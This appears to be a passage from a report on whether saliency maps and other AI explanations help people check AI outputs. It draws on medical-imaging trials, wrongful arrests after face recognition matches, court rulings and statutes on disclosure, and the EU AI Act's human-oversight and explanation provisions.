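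Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. The ratings therefore measured medical accuracy, not faithfulness to the model.

Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. But maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, compared with the suggestion alone, when a poor map accompanied a right answer or a good map accompanied a wrong one. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanations led participants to agree. When quality matched correctness, people with both a map and text did best, scoring 4.5 points higher than those with only a map.

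A false match between lookalikes resembles the bleeding case, because the features that the map marks really are alike.

Written explanations caused more overreliance than saliency maps did. When the AI was wrong, people who saw text explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw maps. Yet participants liked text best and maps least. They also thought the AI was less accurate when it showed maps than when it showed text, although the researchers had made it equally accurate in both cases.

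*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a much larger effect from a different kind of support, citations in a language model's advice to 46 physicians. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time when it had a supporting citation, compared with 34 per cent without one. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92 per cent without one. The experiment involved text and not maps, and the cases with citations may have differed in other ways, but it is still a striking example of evidence that makes people accept both right and wrong answers.

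### What the wider set of trials found

The strongest result in favour of maps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. One group saw only the AI's prediction, and the other also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to diseased and healthy patients, was 79.1 per cent without heatmaps and 83.8 per cent with them. Both groups detected disease in 90.4 per cent of the X-rays that showed it, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68 per cent of healthy X-rays without heatmaps and 77 per cent with them. If maps helped face reviewers in the same way, the reviewers would reject more false matches.

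Other trials have mostly been less encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

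Some of the better studies in the review separated the effect of the map from that of the AI's answer. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, and the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding a saliency map brought it to 88.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the map led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31 per cent of the time. In another, 45 emergency physicians saw heatmaps while treating real patients and did not change their diagnoses.

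Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists, which they left out of their main analysis because the explanations were designed by hand. In that experiment, heatmaps did not reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions. In a separate eye-tracking study, physicians looked at explanations no more closely when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe, which may help explain this result.

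The review concludes that similar cases are more promising than heatmaps, which seems to conflict with the Johns Hopkins experiment. The results may differ because doctors saw different kinds of cases. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, the example always supported the AI's answer, as did the similar bird pictures that made people accept more wrong labels. One of the successful studies in the review instead gave doctors evidence for and against a diagnosis. That study had only ten participants, so its result justifies testing such a display on face reviewers but not yet adopting it.

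In *Co-Annotator* (2026), a study of AI guidance for eye scans, trainee ophthalmologists wanted two or three marked points with a reason for each, instead of a heatmap over the whole image. The study concludes that marking everything of possible interest hinders an expert's search of the image.

### Whether anyone keeps a record of the AI's answer

How a hospital handles the AI's answer may matter as well as how it displays it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. They told the radiologists either that the patient's file would keep the AI's result or that someone would delete it. The supposed AI missed four cancers and raised eight false alarms. These are the radiologists' error rates on those 12 X-rays:

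| Condition | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI's answer, kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI's answer, deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI's answer with a box, kept on file | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists raised significantly fewer false alarms when they expected the AI's answer to be deleted. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to disagree with an AI when the disagreement is recorded. Police reviewers might be similarly reluctant to reject a match that could turn out to be right. The finding supports the view that how a review is organised matters, although the analysis covered only five radiologists.

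Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, but a box appeared only when the AI called an X-ray abnormal, so the cancers that the AI missed had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved radiologists effort, which left them more attention for the cancers that the AI missed. The session with boxes always came last, so radiologists may instead have missed fewer cancers because they had become familiar with the images.

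### From scans to strangers' faces

Wrong AI advice probably misleads people who check identities as it does doctors, because face-matching experiments found the same effect when they tested AI verdicts without maps. The medical results also mean we can't assume that training will solve the problem. But face examiners are much more accurate than untrained reviewers, and nobody has tested whether their skill helps them resist a misleading map.

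The benefits of marking a region are less likely to carry over to checking identifications. A radiologist can check a boxed rib against what an unbroken rib looks like, because general knowledge of anatomy applies to every patient. A reviewer comparing two unfamiliar faces has no such standard, because knowing what noses look like in general is not enough to tell whether two similar ones belong to the same person.

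In medicine, marked regions help with only some errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied radiologists using AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. Marked regions let them find local errors by checking each lesion, but not evaluate the AI's reasoning from the lesions to an overall stage. In a face match, the reviewer may likewise confirm that each marked feature is similar and still have no way to judge whether the similarities are enough to show that both faces belong to the same person.

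Medical errors also differ from false face matches, because an AI that misses a tumour often has nothing to highlight, whereas a false match always has similarities to highlight. And doctors sometimes disagree about the correct diagnosis. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), measured overreliance fell from 15.6 to 11.4 per cent when the researchers left out 23 ambiguous images from a set of 50. Some of the apparent overreliance in medical studies may therefore reflect uncertain diagnoses. Face-matching experiments avoid this problem if the researchers know who is in each photograph.

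One study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues did involve faces. In it, 31 clinical geneticists gave their views on a tool that screens facial photographs for signs of genetic syndromes and marks the regions it used. They were satisfied with it, but the review reports no effect on their accuracy. Geneticists also know which facial features go with a syndrome, so they can check a marked region against that knowledge.

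## Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches

Unlike people in the experiments, police who check a face match can look for evidence beyond the photographs, such as whether the suspect was in town on the day of the crime. In several American cases, officers arrested the wrong person after skipping this step or despite finding evidence against the match.

Most details of these cases come from lawsuits, and the officers may dispute them. Neither a settlement nor a judge's refusal to dismiss a lawsuit establishes what happened. A settlement ends the lawsuit without a verdict, and a judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit only assumes that its claims are true.

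### Robert Williams

In 2018, a thief took designer watches from a shop in Detroit. A face recognition search later returned Robert Williams's driving licence photograph as a possible match, and police arrested him in January 2020. They held him for about 30 hours, according to a list of earlier wrongful arrests in the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a later case.

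The New York Times made the case public in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), which describes who checked the match. An image examiner at the Michigan State Police ran the search on a still from the shop's security video and sent Williams's photograph to the Detroit police. The covering document warned in capital letters that the match was only an investigative lead and not probable cause (the reasonable grounds that American police need for an arrest). Detectives then showed six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor for the shop. The contractor, who had seen the thief only on the video, picked Williams.

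The detectives could first have looked for other evidence, such as the location of Williams's phone or clothes like the thief's, but according to the Times they went straight to the line-up. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that police told Williams during questioning that they had arrested him solely because of the face recognition line-up.

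The error came to light in the same interview, when Williams held the still from the shop beside his face. By his account, a detective then said the computer must have got it wrong. The people who had compared the pictures earlier had only a poor still and a licence photograph.

Prosecutors dropped the charge against Williams and later apologised. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed to stop arresting people based only on a face recognition search followed by a photo line-up. The settlement meant that no trial examined why the check had failed.

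### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars in a series of bank frauds in North Dakota. Face recognition software suggested Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, as a match. In July, US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was looking after four young children. She faced eight felony charges and spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. She did not leave custody until Christmas Eve. Unable to pay her bills from jail, she lost her home, her car and her dog.

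She was released after her lawyer produced bank records showing that she was in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the thefts. Police could have looked for such records before they arrested her. Her release did not depend on anyone comparing the faces again.

What is known about the human check comes mainly from a lawsuit Lipps filed in September 2026 against the city of Fargo and one of its detectives. She alleges that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee, had never visited North Dakota and did not fit the description of the woman in the security footage. Police in neighbouring West Fargo allegedly thought the search result was too weak to support charges by itself. Lipps also alleges that Fargo police had no policy or training on face recognition at the time. If so, the detective may have had no official guidance on how much weight to give the result.

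Lipps alleges that the probe image was the photograph on the fake card, not a still from the security footage, and that the detective did not disclose this. A fake card may show someone other than the person using it, so even a correct match would not have shown who withdrew the money.

### Robert Dillon

The fullest account of a failed check comes from Florida, where Robert Dillon sued the police in June 2026. In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach had repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. A police officer photographed the security footage with a phone as it played on a computer screen. The photographs showed the man's face at an angle and partly in shadow. Dillon's lawyers believe police searched with these photographs or similar ones, although officers had access to the footage itself.

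A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and emailed the result to the investigating officer, whose notes describe it as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. According to the complaint, the sergeant did not say how many other candidates the search had returned, what their scores were or how poor the probe image was, and the email did not warn that the result was only a lead. The lawyers make these claims "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe them but lack direct proof.

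Even the system that produced the 93 per cent score is uncertain. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the first version of the lawsuit, said that the search used FACES, a database of more than 38 million images run by the sheriff of Pinellas County. The revised version, filed in July, no longer names the system the sergeant used. Nobody can tell what a score of 93 meant without knowing which system produced it.

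The investigating officer compared the faces, but only after receiving the score. Dillon recalls the officer telling him by phone that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the video and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose.

The officer had other reasons to doubt the match. The restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Number plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. This gave the match no support, though it did not prove that Dillon was elsewhere. The man had apparently ordered through the restaurant's app or website, and the order records could have led police to his name, phone number or payment card. Dillon's lawyers believe police never asked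 for those records.

The manager picked Dillon from a photo line-up and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". The officer then applied for an arrest warrant. The application mentioned the 93 per cent match, but the officer allegedly did not tell the judge about the plate search, the distance, the phone call or the quality of the probe. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges two months later. The complaint gives no reason for their decision.

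The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office has conceded part of this. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) quotes the office as saying that face recognition results "are never 'matches'" and that finding probable cause from a result alone was wrong. But the office was defending its own training and blaming another department's officer. The two Jacksonville agencies told ABC News that they could not comment. Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy calling search results "strictly investigative leads", but according to the complaint, the policy did not explain how to corroborate them.

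### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the November 2026 ruling

In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. A detective ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. The software returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. According to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man*, in the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), the lawsuit does not explain why the detective chose Osorio, who claims that he and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair.

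The detective allegedly made no further checks before police arrested and jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, Florence police policy treated face recognition only as a source of leads. The detective denies wrongdoing.

On 6 November 2026, the federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. He held that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which cites Reuters. Meredith also rejected, for now, the detective's claim to qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits for damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

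A judge deciding whether to issue a warrant can consider only what the police disclose. Meredith wrote that there was "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. Dillon makes a similar complaint about the warrant in his case.

The court ruled on the law and did not find that the detective did what Osorio alleges. It is a trial-level court, so other courts do not have to follow its ruling. The ruling requires evidence beyond the match, however the software displays it, but the court did not specify what a reviewer should see on the screen.

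A model policy for Kentucky police from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) similarly says that face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause". But the cases of Williams, Dillon and Osorio suggest that such warnings are not enough, since in all three a document or policy reportedly told police that a match was only a lead.

### Why a line-up is not independent evidence

In the Williams and Dillon cases, police treated a witness's choice from a photo line-up as support for the match. But in each case the search had picked out an innocent man because he looked like the culprit. The line-up tested that same resemblance, so the witness could more easily confirm the error than expose it.

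The other photographs in the line-up make this worse, because police usually choose people who resemble the suspect so that he does not stand out. If the suspect is an innocent lookalike, the others resemble him and not the culprit, so he probably looks more like the person the witness remembers than anyone else on the page does. According to the ACLU, the witness's choice "merely repeats" the match and does not corroborate it.

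Bayes' rule shows how much the evidence loses. The odds that the suspect is guilty, after a witness picks him, are

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{picked})}{P(\text{innocent} \mid \text{picked})} = \frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})} \times \frac{P(\text{picked} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{picked} \mid \text{innocent})}$$

Suppose that the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before the line-up, and that a witness would pick a guilty suspect 80 per cent of the time. If police suspected him because he owned the getaway car, an innocent suspect should look no more like the culprit than the other five men do. A witness who always picks someone would choose him about one time in six. If police found him through a face search, the witness might choose him 60 per cent of the time even if he were innocent. These figures are invented, but they show the difference:

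| How police found the suspect | Picked if guilty | Picked if innocent | Chance of guilt after being picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| He owned the getaway car | 80% | 17% | 83% |
| A face search returned him | 80% | 60% | 57% |

The witness's choice raises the chance of guilt from 50 to 83 per cent in the first case but only to 57 per cent in the second. This holds even if the witness sounds certain, because a close lookalike can produce real certainty. The line-up is still useful for ruling people out, since the chance of guilt would fall to 33 per cent if the witness did not pick the man from the face search.

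The way police showed the photographs to the manager in Dillon's case may have increased the risk of misidentification. An officer presented them one at a time and then all six together, which let her compare them and choose the closest match. She had seen the real culprit several times, but that did not protect Dillon.

The contractor who picked out Williams was an even weaker witness, having seen the thief only on video. With no memory of the theft itself, the contractor was in effect another reviewer comparing Williams's photograph with the same footage.

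A second reviewer can repeat an error even without a line-up. A letter from the ACLU (2026) describes how Maryland police came to suspect Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and was not involved in the Detroit case. An alert based on face recognition suggested her name to a bank's fraud investigator, who compared her arrest photographs with stills from the bank's cameras and told police that this "resulted in the identification of Williams". The investigator was relying on the same resemblance that had led the system to suggest her.

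Corroboration has to come from evidence other than the suspect's looks, such as bank records, phone location or fingerprints. Such evidence could support a true match, and it can expose a false one even when the two people look very alike. It cleared Lipps, and Osorio also had to show that he was somewhere else.

### How often police skip corroboration

For *Arrested by AI* (2025), The Washington Post reviewed records from 23 police departments that had kept detailed information on their use of face recognition. It found that 15 of the departments, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software despite having no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the department's own rules.

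So the practice extends beyond a few careless departments. But the Post counted departments that had done this at least once, so its count doesn't show what share of matches led to such an arrest. Many other departments keep no detailed records, and they may be better or worse.

Officers rarely admit to skipping corroboration, but one reportedly did so under oath. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes a complaint about the arrest of a man named Killinger in Nevada. According to the complaint, the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on face recognition required corroboration and that there had been none, and took full responsibility.

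As of July 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed an incorrect face recognition result. In more than half, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up. The current number is probably somewhat higher, because the ACLU's list of names does not include Osorio or Killinger, and *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) has since reported another case involving the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office.

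These cases cannot show how often face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest. Nobody knows how many arrests follow a face recognition search, and a wrongly arrested person may never learn that police ran one. The list also leaves out every false match that a reviewer caught, because those matches led to no arrest and so to no lawsuit.

### What a saliency map could have changed

The lawsuits and news reports on the four main cases describe photographs, a score and an email, but don't indicate that any reviewer saw a saliency map. Asking whether a map could have prevented these arrests is still useful, because each match went wrong in a different way.

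The thief in the Detroit video wore a baseball cap. A saliency map might have marked the cap as unlike anything in Williams's licence photograph, but published maps of true matches also mark hats this way. The map might also have shown that the score depended on a small part of the face, and the state examiner might then have decided not to send the lead. But the detectives did not look for other evidence despite a warning in capital letters, so a saliency map would probably not have stopped them from arresting Williams.

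If Lipps's account of the probe is right, a map would have helped her even less. It would have shown how her face compared with the photograph on the fake card, and nothing about the woman in the security footage. A plain label showing where the probe came from would have given a reviewer a better reason to stop.

Dillon's case offers the best argument for a map. The probe was apparently a photograph of a screen, with the face partly in shadow, so the score may have depended on glare or shadow. A map could have shown the sergeant this. But the investigating officer seems to have received only a name and a percentage, so he would not have seen the map unless the sergeant sent it on. A map might also have marked Dillon's scar as a difference, if the scar was visible in the database photograph and had lowered the score. The officer did not need a map to learn about the scar, because Dillon had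 described it to him.

If Osorio and the suspect really had little in common beyond facial hair, a saliency map might have coloured the beard and left most of the face blank, which could have made a careful reviewer suspicious. But the software had also returned another man, and his map would have had red areas too. Even without maps, the two results showed that at least one candidate was wrong, and Osorio says the differences in his face were obvious.

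A map is most likely to help a reviewer who has overlooked something in the photographs. Dillon and Lipps instead allege that officers went ahead despite knowing of evidence against the match, which resembles the strong form of automation bias. Osorio says the detective never looked for the evidence that later cleared him, which is closer to the weak form.

Even the role of automation bias in these arrests is partly an inference. Officers can become just as attached to a suspect named by an informant, and the FBI held on to its identification of Mayfield after the Spanish police had disagreed. The cases include no comparison that would separate trust in the software from ordinary stubbornness or haste. They are good evidence that police sometimes give a match too much weight and make arrests without corroboration. No reviewer is known to have seen a saliency map, so the cases cannot show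 whether maps help or mislead.

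## Can a person contest a match with a saliency map?

Robert Williams contested his match by holding the image from the shop's security camera beside his face, but he had already been arrested. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. An explanation meant to help that person challenge a decision has a different purpose from one meant to help a reviewer make it.

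A defendant may have months to contest a match, an expert witness and information the reviewer lacked, such as where he was on the day of the crime, while a reviewer has limited time and does not know whether the match is right. So a saliency map that left reviewers no more accurate could still help a defence lawyer show, for example, that the score depended on the peak of a cap. Faithfulness also matters more here, because a defendant who tells a court that the matcher relied on a cap needs that to be true. Fok and Weld, by contrast, accept an explanation that makes an answer easier to check, even if the model did not use it.

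### What a challenge requires

A saliency map supplies very little of what a person needs to challenge a match:

| What the person needs | Why it matters | Does a saliency map supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that police ran a search | Nobody can challenge a match they have not heard of | No |
| The probe, before and after any edits | It may be blurred, shadowed or altered | Partly: the map lies over the image that police searched with, but not the original |
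| The candidate list, with scores | Other people may have scored as high or higher | No: the map covers one pair and does not give its score |
| The matcher's error rates | They indicate how often a match like this is wrong | No |
| The reviewer's notes | They may reveal doubts, or that the reviewer saw the score first | No: the map concerns the matcher, not the reviewer |
| Someone with the power to reverse the decision | Otherwise a good argument changes nothing | No |

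The map shows which parts of the image influenced the score, but this information is hard to use by itself. For example, if police pasted another person's eyes into the probe image and the map marked the eyes, the defendant would need the original photograph to discover that those eyes were not the culprit's.

### State v. Arteaga

The first important American ruling on these materials came from New Jersey. In November 2019, an armed man robbed a shop in the town of West New York. Detectives sent a still from the shop's camera to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent all the raw footage to the New York City police. A detective there chose a still, ran a search and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match".

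The employee and the shop's manager then each picked Arteaga from a set of photographs. The manager had not been there during the robbery but thought she recognised the man from an earlier visit. Police had little other evidence, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), and Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey.

His lawyers asked for 13 items, including the original probe and every edited copy, the candidate list with scores, the error rates, the analyst's report and training, the software's source code, and details of the database. Prosecutors handed over the matched photograph, the top ten candidates for each still and some handwritten notes. The trial judge refused the rest, reasoning that the software had only supplied a photograph and that the witnesses had provided the grounds for arrest.

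In June 2023, the New Jersey Appellate Division, in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), reversed that decision. It pointed out that if the match is wrong, a photo line-up built around it leaves the witness with no culprit to choose. Arteaga therefore needed the material to challenge the witnesses and the investigation, and to argue that someone else was guilty. Prosecutors objected that nobody knew whether the material would help him. The court replied that nobody could know without seeing it. It ordered them to produce the other 11 items, but allowed the trial judge to protect trade secrets by restricting who saw them. It did not throw out the witnesses' identifications.

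None of the 13 items is a saliency map. The closest is the third, which requests a list of the facial measurements or "nodal points" that the system uses and the weight it gives to each. Modern matchers do not measure separate features of a face, so the developer may have no such list to hand over. A saliency map might be the nearest substitute, but it would describe only one pair of photographs, not the system in general.

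### A minimum in place of a checklist

Three years later, in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that defendants are not automatically entitled to all 13 items. Prosecutors had charged Miles with murder over a 2021 shooting in Jersey City. No camera recorded the shooting, and no witness identified him as the gunman. An informant recognised a man in footage from nearby but knew him only by a nickname, and gave police his Instagram username. Police searched with the profile picture, and an officer's report described the result as "a positive match" for Miles.

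Prosecutors gave the defence four pages of results, apparently from two searches. Miles ranked eighth out of ten in one search, and five pictures of him were the top five results in the other. The state police had no record of any request, and the public defender's office told the court that the source of the results was unclear.

The court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the tools, including the software's name, maker and version, documents on its error rates, the database and the operator. They also had to disclose how police used the tools, including the original probe image, any edited copies and the photographs that matched. The court wrote that in most cases a fair trial will require at least this basic information.

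For source code and other trade secrets, by contrast, whoever wants to keep them secret must first show good cause, and the defendant must then show a particular need for them. Arteaga had supported his request with a detailed statement from an expert, but Miles had not, and Miles's lawyer told the court that he did not know how helpful the source code would be.

A candidate list can be more useful to a defendant than a map, as the four pages illustrate. A map for Miles would probably have marked some features he shared with the man in the profile picture. His lawyers could see from his rank that other people had scored higher, which they could use to argue that police had the wrong man. The two searches also differed, which gave the lawyers a reason to question how police had run them.

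The ruling protects people facing criminal charges. Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, asks what protects everyone else. If police question and release someone, or prosecutors drop the charges early, that person may never reach the stage when disclosure is due.

### Maryland's disclosure law

Maryland settled many of these questions by statute. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024), in force since October 2024, prosecutors must disclose that police used face recognition, which systems they used, which databases they searched and every result that led to further investigation. They must do this even if the defence doesn't ask, according to EDRM's *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* (2026).

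Maryland's duty to disclose is narrower than New Jersey's in some respects. The disclosure section does not mention the probe, any edits to it or the matcher's error rates. It also covers only results that police followed up, so prosecutors could argue that it excludes higher-ranked candidates whom police ignored. Other Maryland disclosure rules may fill some of these gaps.

Late disclosure can be nearly as bad as none. In a Maryland case against a man named Johnson, prosecutors revealed only days before trial that they had used face recognition to identify him. They did not name the software or say whether it had produced other leads. The judge offered to postpone the trial but refused to dismiss the case. An appeals court later reversed Johnson's conviction, according to the Public Justice Center, which had supported his appeal.

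Under the statute, a match also cannot be the only basis for probable cause, and prosecutors cannot introduce it at trial. A trained person must independently verify a result before police use it in an investigation, though the law does not specify whether that person may see the score first. Anyone can sue a police agency to make it comply, so someone has the power to order a correction, the last item in the table. But an innocent suspect may be in jail while the lawsuit proceeds.

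### The Detroit settlement

Williams's settlement with Detroit regulates the investigation itself in more detail. Its terms appear with the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Police may run a search only on a still image, and only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or the most serious kind of home invasion. The watch theft that led to Williams's arrest would presumably not qualify.

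Police can no longer make an arrest or request a warrant based only on a match and a line-up. They need further independent and reliable evidence, and two commanding officers must approve in writing. Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that there is reliable evidence against the suspect apart from the match. The line-up cannot include a picture that came from the search. Witnesses must have seen the suspect in person, which would have ruled out the contractor who picked Williams after watching a video. The officer must show the photographs one at a time and must not know which one is the suspect.

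The police must attach a report to any warrant request based on a face recognition search. The report has to include the original probe image and any edited version, and list anything that might make the result less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. It also gives the number of other pictures of the suspect in the database and their dates. A defendant can use this information, because a match looks weaker if the database held six other pictures of him and the search returned none.

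The directive does not require the report to include the similarity score, the other candidates or a saliency map. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead, but nothing requires the second examiner to judge the faces without knowing the first one's answer.

Detroit also agreed to audit past arrests that followed a search and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, but only if Williams or the defendants ask it to. Another person wrongly arrested in Detroit could not enforce the terms directly, but might still bring a separate claim under the US Constitution.

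### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the people who build and use a system as well as the evidence it produces. It classes remote biometric identification as high-risk. Remote identification includes searching a database for someone filmed by a camera, but not checking a traveller against their own passport photograph.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the output and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment a matcher's labels influenced people even after researchers told them to disregard the labels.

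The same article comes closest to mentioning saliency maps where it requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". A saliency map could be one of these tools, but the article does not require developers to provide one. A developer might meet the requirement with clear instructions and a well-explained score.

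For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent, trained people have separately verified it. But this rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum work where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so governments could exempt the searches in which a false match does the most harm.

Even where the rule applies, it allows weak checks. A recital, one of the Act's explanatory passages, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The article does not specify whether "separately" means that the second person must not know the first person's answer. In the Mayfield case, the second examiner knew the first examiner's answer and agreed with the mistaken identification.

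### When a match cannot be the only reason

The European Commission's *Article 26* places duties on organisations that use these systems. When police search recorded images, they cannot take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output". The article does not define how much additional evidence is enough. An officer might claim that comparing the photographs again, or showing them to a witness, is sufficient. Detroit's rules explicitly require evidence beyond the match and the line-up.

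For some searches, police also need permission, within 48 hours at the latest, from a court or from an independent authority whose decision a court can review. They do not need it for the initial identification of a possible suspect when verifiable facts directly link the search to the crime. A search for an unknown thief filmed by a shop camera would probably be exempt.

The article requires police to record each search in the case file and show the record to regulators on request, but it does not give the suspect the same access. Organisations must generally tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, though a separate EU directive governs what police have to tell them. A suspect may therefore depend on other laws to learn that a search took place.

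### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can create exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

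This is a right to an explanation of the decision, not of the similarity score. Police might satisfy it by explaining that a search returned the person's photograph, that two officers confirmed the match and that phone records supported it. A saliency map would not explain any of those steps, and the article does not require one.

BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. That would support asking for the probe or the error rates. But the legal article does not list these materials or give anyone the power to reverse a match.

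In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and delayed these duties. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply to biometric systems from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

The published dates do not settle whether people can already use the right to an explanation in Article 86. The amended *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and the exceptions reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* do not include Article 86, so on its face the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a biometric system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A police force could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

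### An interpretable matcher or a tested one

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, would give defendants more than these laws do. In *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023), they call for a right to interpretable forensic AI and argue that the government should bear a heavy burden to justify using a black box in a criminal case. They reject the idea that interpretable systems must be less accurate.

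Their argument shows a weakness in the order for source code. The code describes how a neural network learns and calculates, but what the network responds to in a face depends on millions of numbers learned from photographs. An expert could read all the code without finding out why Arteaga's picture scored highly. With an interpretable matcher, the expert could follow each step from the photographs to the score and challenge a particular step. A saliency map offers much less because it is an approximation, and different methods can mark different features for the same pair.

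The reply is that a defendant mainly needs to know how often matches like theirs are wrong. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, argued in a brief for Miles's case that police systems differ substantially in accuracy and that each search has its own risk of error. An expert can measure that risk without understanding how the network works.

Suppose the expert runs 1,000 searches with similarly blurred stills of people who are in the database, and the right person scores at least as high as the defendant did in 800 of them. In another 1,000 searches, for people who are not in the database, a stranger scores that high in 300. The score then multiplies the odds that the defendant is the man in the probe, and not a stranger returned because the culprit was absent, by only

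$$\frac{800/1000}{300/1000} \approx 2.7$$

These numbers are invented, but a jury could use a result like this to judge how much weight to give the match. A saliency map that highlights the nose or brows could not provide it. An interpretable matcher would need the same test, because knowing exactly why two faces scored highly does not show how many strangers would score as high.

Testing also has a weakness, because it describes a group of similar searches and could miss a flaw in one match, such as a score that depends on a cap. A saliency map might help the expert find that flaw. The expert could then cover the cap, rerun the comparison and see whether the score falls below the threshold. This would require a working copy of the matcher, which was not among Arteaga's 13 items.

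The reply is more convincing in most defendants' cases, because when a system falsely matches two lookalikes, there may be no flaw for an explanation to reveal. But it depends on someone testing the system with photographs like the one in the case. Published error rates from clear photographs could make a match from a dark, blurred image seem far more reliable than it is.

### A map in front of a judge or jury

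Prosecutors in both New Jersey cases said they would not use the face recognition results at trial and planned to rely on the witnesses instead. This makes it risky for the defence to attack the match, because doing so means telling the jury that a computer picked out the defendant. New Jersey's courts already treat a similar disclosure, an officer's explanation for including someone in a photo line-up, as highly prejudicial because it can suggest that police have incriminating information the jury has not heard.

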